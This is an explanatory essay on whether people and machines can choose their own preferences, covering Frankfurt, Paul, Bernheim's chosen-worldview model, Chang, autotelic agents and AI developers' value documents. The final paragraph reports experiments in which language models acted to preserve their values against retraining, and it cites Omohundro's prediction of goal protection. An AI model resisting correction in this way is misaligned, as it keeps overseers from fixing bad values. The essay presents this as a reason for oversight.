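### Wanting to want something else

People can want to change their preferences even when nobody else is watching. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted an addict who is content to want a drug with one who wishes his desire for it didn't move him. Richard Jeffrey discussed a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would rather have the opposite preference. Amartya Sen proposed that people can rank whole sets of preferences, for example by how moral they are.

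Such a smoker needn't be inconsistent. Suppose smoking has a utility of 6, abstaining with a craving 3, and abstaining without a craving 10. The smoker will smoke today, and would also take a pill that removed the craving for good. Both choices maximise the same utilities, as long as the description of each outcome includes what the smoker will want. Taking the pill fits the realistic agent's test, because the smoker approves of the change before making it.

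*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that economists should collect data on what people want to want, because it reveals what they value and who they wish to become. Economists could use the data when a person's choices conflict and it is unclear which one shows what is good for that person.

But a preference about preferences isn't always wiser than the preference it's about. Someone with a strict upbringing may wish they didn't enjoy dancing, and we might think the enjoyment is fine and the wish is the problem. We could ask whether they want to have that wish, but we could then ask the same question about their answer. Frankfurt thought a person could end this regress by wholeheartedly identifying with a desire. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should represent what the whole person wants.

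### Choices that change the chooser

The smoker knows what life without cravings would be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed choices where people can't know this in advance, such as whether to have a first child. Paul argues that people can learn what being a parent is like only by becoming one, and that doing so is likely to change what they care about most. Would-be parents therefore can't give the outcome a utility by imagining it, and without that utility they can't calculate which option is better.

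Paul suggests that prospective parents should decide whether they want to discover what parenthood is like, whatever it turns out to be. Strohmaier and Messerli think this is in tension with Paul's view that an authentic choice requires imagining what it would be like to experience the outcomes, because someone can value discovery without imagining what they will discover.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that people can treat an unknown utility as one more uncertainty and use evidence from others to estimate it. If 40% of parents similar to the chooser find that having children has a utility of 2, and 60% find that it is 4, its expected utility is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objects that this averages numbers from different people's scales, so the method needs a richer kind of utility than preferences between lotteries can supply.

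Another reply is that the unknown part may not matter enough to change the decision. Reuter and Messerli consider someone who gives 40% of the weight to a partner's wishes, 35% to money and 25% to what parenthood will feel like. If the partner wants a child and the financial effects are neutral, having a child scores at least 0.575 and not having one at most 0.425, however parenthood feels. When they asked people how much each factor mattered to them, the answers often made such a decision possible. Chituc and colleagues object that people may give little weight to the experience because it is hard to judge, not because it is unimportant.

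Even someone who could predict the experience perfectly would have to decide which preferences count. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Anne, who wants to keep travelling with her partner but expects that if she had a baby she would prefer to have settled down. Isaacs thinks she should maximise expected utility by her current preferences, which means she should keep travelling. Pettigrew thinks she should use a weighted average of her past, present and possible future preferences.

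Here is how an average of present and future preferences could work. Suppose Anne now gives travelling 10 and having a child 4. If she has a child, she will come to give that life 10. If she keeps travelling, the novelty will wear off and she will give it 6. With weight w on her future preferences, the scores are

having a child: 4(1 − w) + 10w = 4 + 6w

travelling: 10(1 − w) + 6w = 10 − 4w

She should have the child if w is above 0.6. On Isaacs's view, w is zero.

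Ignoring the future entirely seems too strict. People who save for retirement usually care about what they will want then, even if they don't want it now. Isaacs can answer that their present preferences already include concern for their future wishes. But an average can give a future self far too much influence. In the table at the start of this section, an agent that gave its future utilities a weight of 9% would score the new function at 0.91 × 2 + 0.09 × 100 = 10.82, which is better than 10, so it would adopt that function and become content with anything. Pettigrew could rule this out by denying that the 100 belongs on the same scale, or by giving such a future self no weight. Either way, Anne needs some view about which future selves should get weight.

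### A theory of chosen preferences

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, built an economic model around a similar average. A person has a worldview, which determines how much they enjoy each thing they might do. In each period they do what their current worldview favours and choose the worldview they will have in the next one. To evaluate a future period, they use

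λ × (its utility by their present worldview) + (1 − λ) × (its utility by the worldview they will then have)

The economists call a person with a low λ "mindset flexible". A person with a λ of 1 resembles the realistic agent, and one with a λ of 0 resembles the hedonistic agent.

Suppose someone can be ambitious or easygoing, and can work long hours or short ones:

| Worldview | Long hours | Short hours |
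|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 8 | 2 |
| Easygoing | 3 | 10 |

An ambitious person who stays ambitious gets 8 in each period. If they became easygoing, they would work short hours, which they now value at 2λ + 10(1 − λ). If λ is one half, that value is 6, so they stay ambitious, even though an easygoing person is happier. They would switch if λ were below a quarter.

People can also start with a mixture of the two worldviews, but in this case they don't keep it. With λ at one half, anyone who starts more than about 69% ambitious becomes wholly ambitious, and anyone who starts below that becomes wholly easygoing. Two people with the same opportunities and very similar initial values can therefore end up with opposite values.

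Bernheim and colleagues prove that temporary policies can have permanent effects on people like this. Suppose a government bans long hours for several years. An ambitious person who stays ambitious gets only 2 a year during the ban, whereas becoming easygoing is worth 6 by the mixed standard. If the ban lasts long enough, they become easygoing and keep working short hours after it ends. A temporary tax or subsidy has the same effect if it is large enough to determine what people do.

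The model can also produce sour grapes. Suppose a person can work only long hours, but the restriction might end in any year. They gradually become more ambitious, because ambition makes long hours more enjoyable. They return to being easygoing if the restriction ends early, but if it ends after they pass the 69% mark, they stay ambitious and don't take the short hours they once wanted.

People change more slowly if one worldview makes everything more enjoyable. Suppose the easygoing person's utility for long hours in the table were 9 instead of 3. By the formulas in Bernheim and colleagues' proof, an ambitious person who has λ at a quarter and values each year 10% less than the one before would be 87% ambitious in the next year, then 63%, then 14%, and then not at all. They would work long hours until the last step. Relaxing a little makes the long hours more pleasant, but relaxing completely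 would make them cut their hours, which they aren't yet willing to do. Each year they are more relaxed, and so willing to go further.

In a version where people also choose how flexible they will be, anyone who remains ambitious enough to keep working long hours makes themselves as inflexible as possible. This protects their remaining ambition from a future self who would give up more of it, which is close to what Omohundro predicted machines would do.

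Bernheim and colleagues' model also implies that people are relatively less averse to large risks than to small ones, because they adjust their worldview after a large gain or loss but don't bother after a small one. This suggests a possible explanation for the caution about small bets in Rabin's argument.

The economists derive these consequences from their model and offer them as potential explanations of behaviour, not established ones. The model also requires utilities to be comparable across worldviews, because otherwise "an easygoing person is happier" would mean nothing. It would be hard to tell from someone's behaviour whether they chose a new worldview or the change just happened to them.

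### Is there always a deeper standard?

A sceptic can say that none of these people really chooses their utilities, because each relies on a deeper standard that they didn't choose. This is clearly right about the incumbent, who acquires a love of fighting to make money, and it is also right about the smoker, who takes the pill because of a preference that the pill doesn't change. Both choose some of their preferences as a means of satisfying others, much as they might choose a car.

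The reply is weaker when the change happens in steps. At each step, the person who is becoming easygoing uses a standard that is partly the product of the previous step, so little of the original standard may be left by the end. The sceptic can point out that λ stays fixed throughout, but λ only sets how much to trust one's present values, not what to value. The sceptic could also say, correctly, that the person didn't choose their starting point, but the person's experiences and the policies they live under also affect where they end up.

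Anne's case is difficult for a different reason, because she may have no settled view about how much weight her future preferences deserve. If so, she has no deeper standard to apply and has to settle the weight as she makes the decision.

The philosopher Ruth Chang goes further and thinks that when someone's reasons run out, they can create a new one by committing themselves to an option. Suppose someone is choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy, and has what decision theorists would usually call a preferential gap between them. Chang would say the two careers are "on a par", and that if the person commits to philosophy, they have more reason to pursue it than if they had merely picked it at random.

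Chang allows commitments to create reasons only when the reasons people already have don't settle the choice. Otherwise, people could justify anything by committing to it. This limit is itself a standard that nobody chose, but it leaves the choice between the two careers open. If Chang is right that commitment does more than break a tie, a person who commits to one career has chosen part of what they value, and no deeper standard required that choice.

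It is harder to show that commitment does more than break a tie. Someone who has started a philosophy degree has ordinary reasons to continue, such as fees paid and friends made. So to test Chang's claim, we would need someone who has committed to philosophy but hasn't yet acted on that commitment, and who then drifts into law without learning anything new. Chang's view implies that this person has ignored a reason, but anyone who thinks the person has only changed their mind will see nothing wrong.

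### Machines that set their own goals

Some machines, called "autotelic" agents, already choose their own goals in a limited sense. They set goals and learn to achieve them, but their designers supply the criterion for which goals are worth pursuing. A common one is learning progress, or how quickly the agent is improving at a task. Suppose a robot's success rate over the last hour rose from 20% to 50% at stacking blocks, rose from 95% to 96% at pushing them, and stayed at zero at juggling them. The robot will practise stacking until it stops improving, then move on to another task.

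The choice of criterion strongly affects what an agent does. An agent that seeks out whatever surprises it may stare forever at a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next picture. An agent that seeks learning progress moves on from static because it doesn't get better at predicting it. Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft, used a language model to propose its own tasks, but its designers had instructed the model to aim at discovering as many different things as possible. Like the incumbent that chose a taste for fighting, such agents choose goals to satisfy a standard that someone else has fixed.

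Companies that develop language models differ in how much they involve a model in deciding its values. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, prohibited a model from pursuing goals beyond those that follow from its instructions and the document itself. They specifically ruled out self-preservation and gathering resources as ends in themselves.

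Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the model a larger part in shaping its values. Anthropic explains its reasons for the values it trains, says it hopes Claude will endorse them on reflection, and commits to seeking Claude's feedback and developing ways for it to express disagreement. In November 2025 the company had also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models, though it didn't promise to act on those preferences. But Anthropic still makes the final decision, and it asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it, even if Claude is confident that its own values are right.

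Anthropic acknowledges that a model's agreement is weak evidence that the values are good, because training on the document helps produce the agreement. Likewise, the person who bought the concert ticket can't use their new taste to show that buying it was wise. Disagreement may be more informative, since training didn't aim to produce it, but it could also be an accident of training.

In some experiments, language models have acted to keep their existing values when they had reason to think that training would change them. A realistic agent would do the same, which is the main reason not to let it choose its own utilities. An agent with bad values will judge every proposed correction by those values and be most confident in rejecting the corrections it most needs, although an agent with good values is likely to judge changes to them well.
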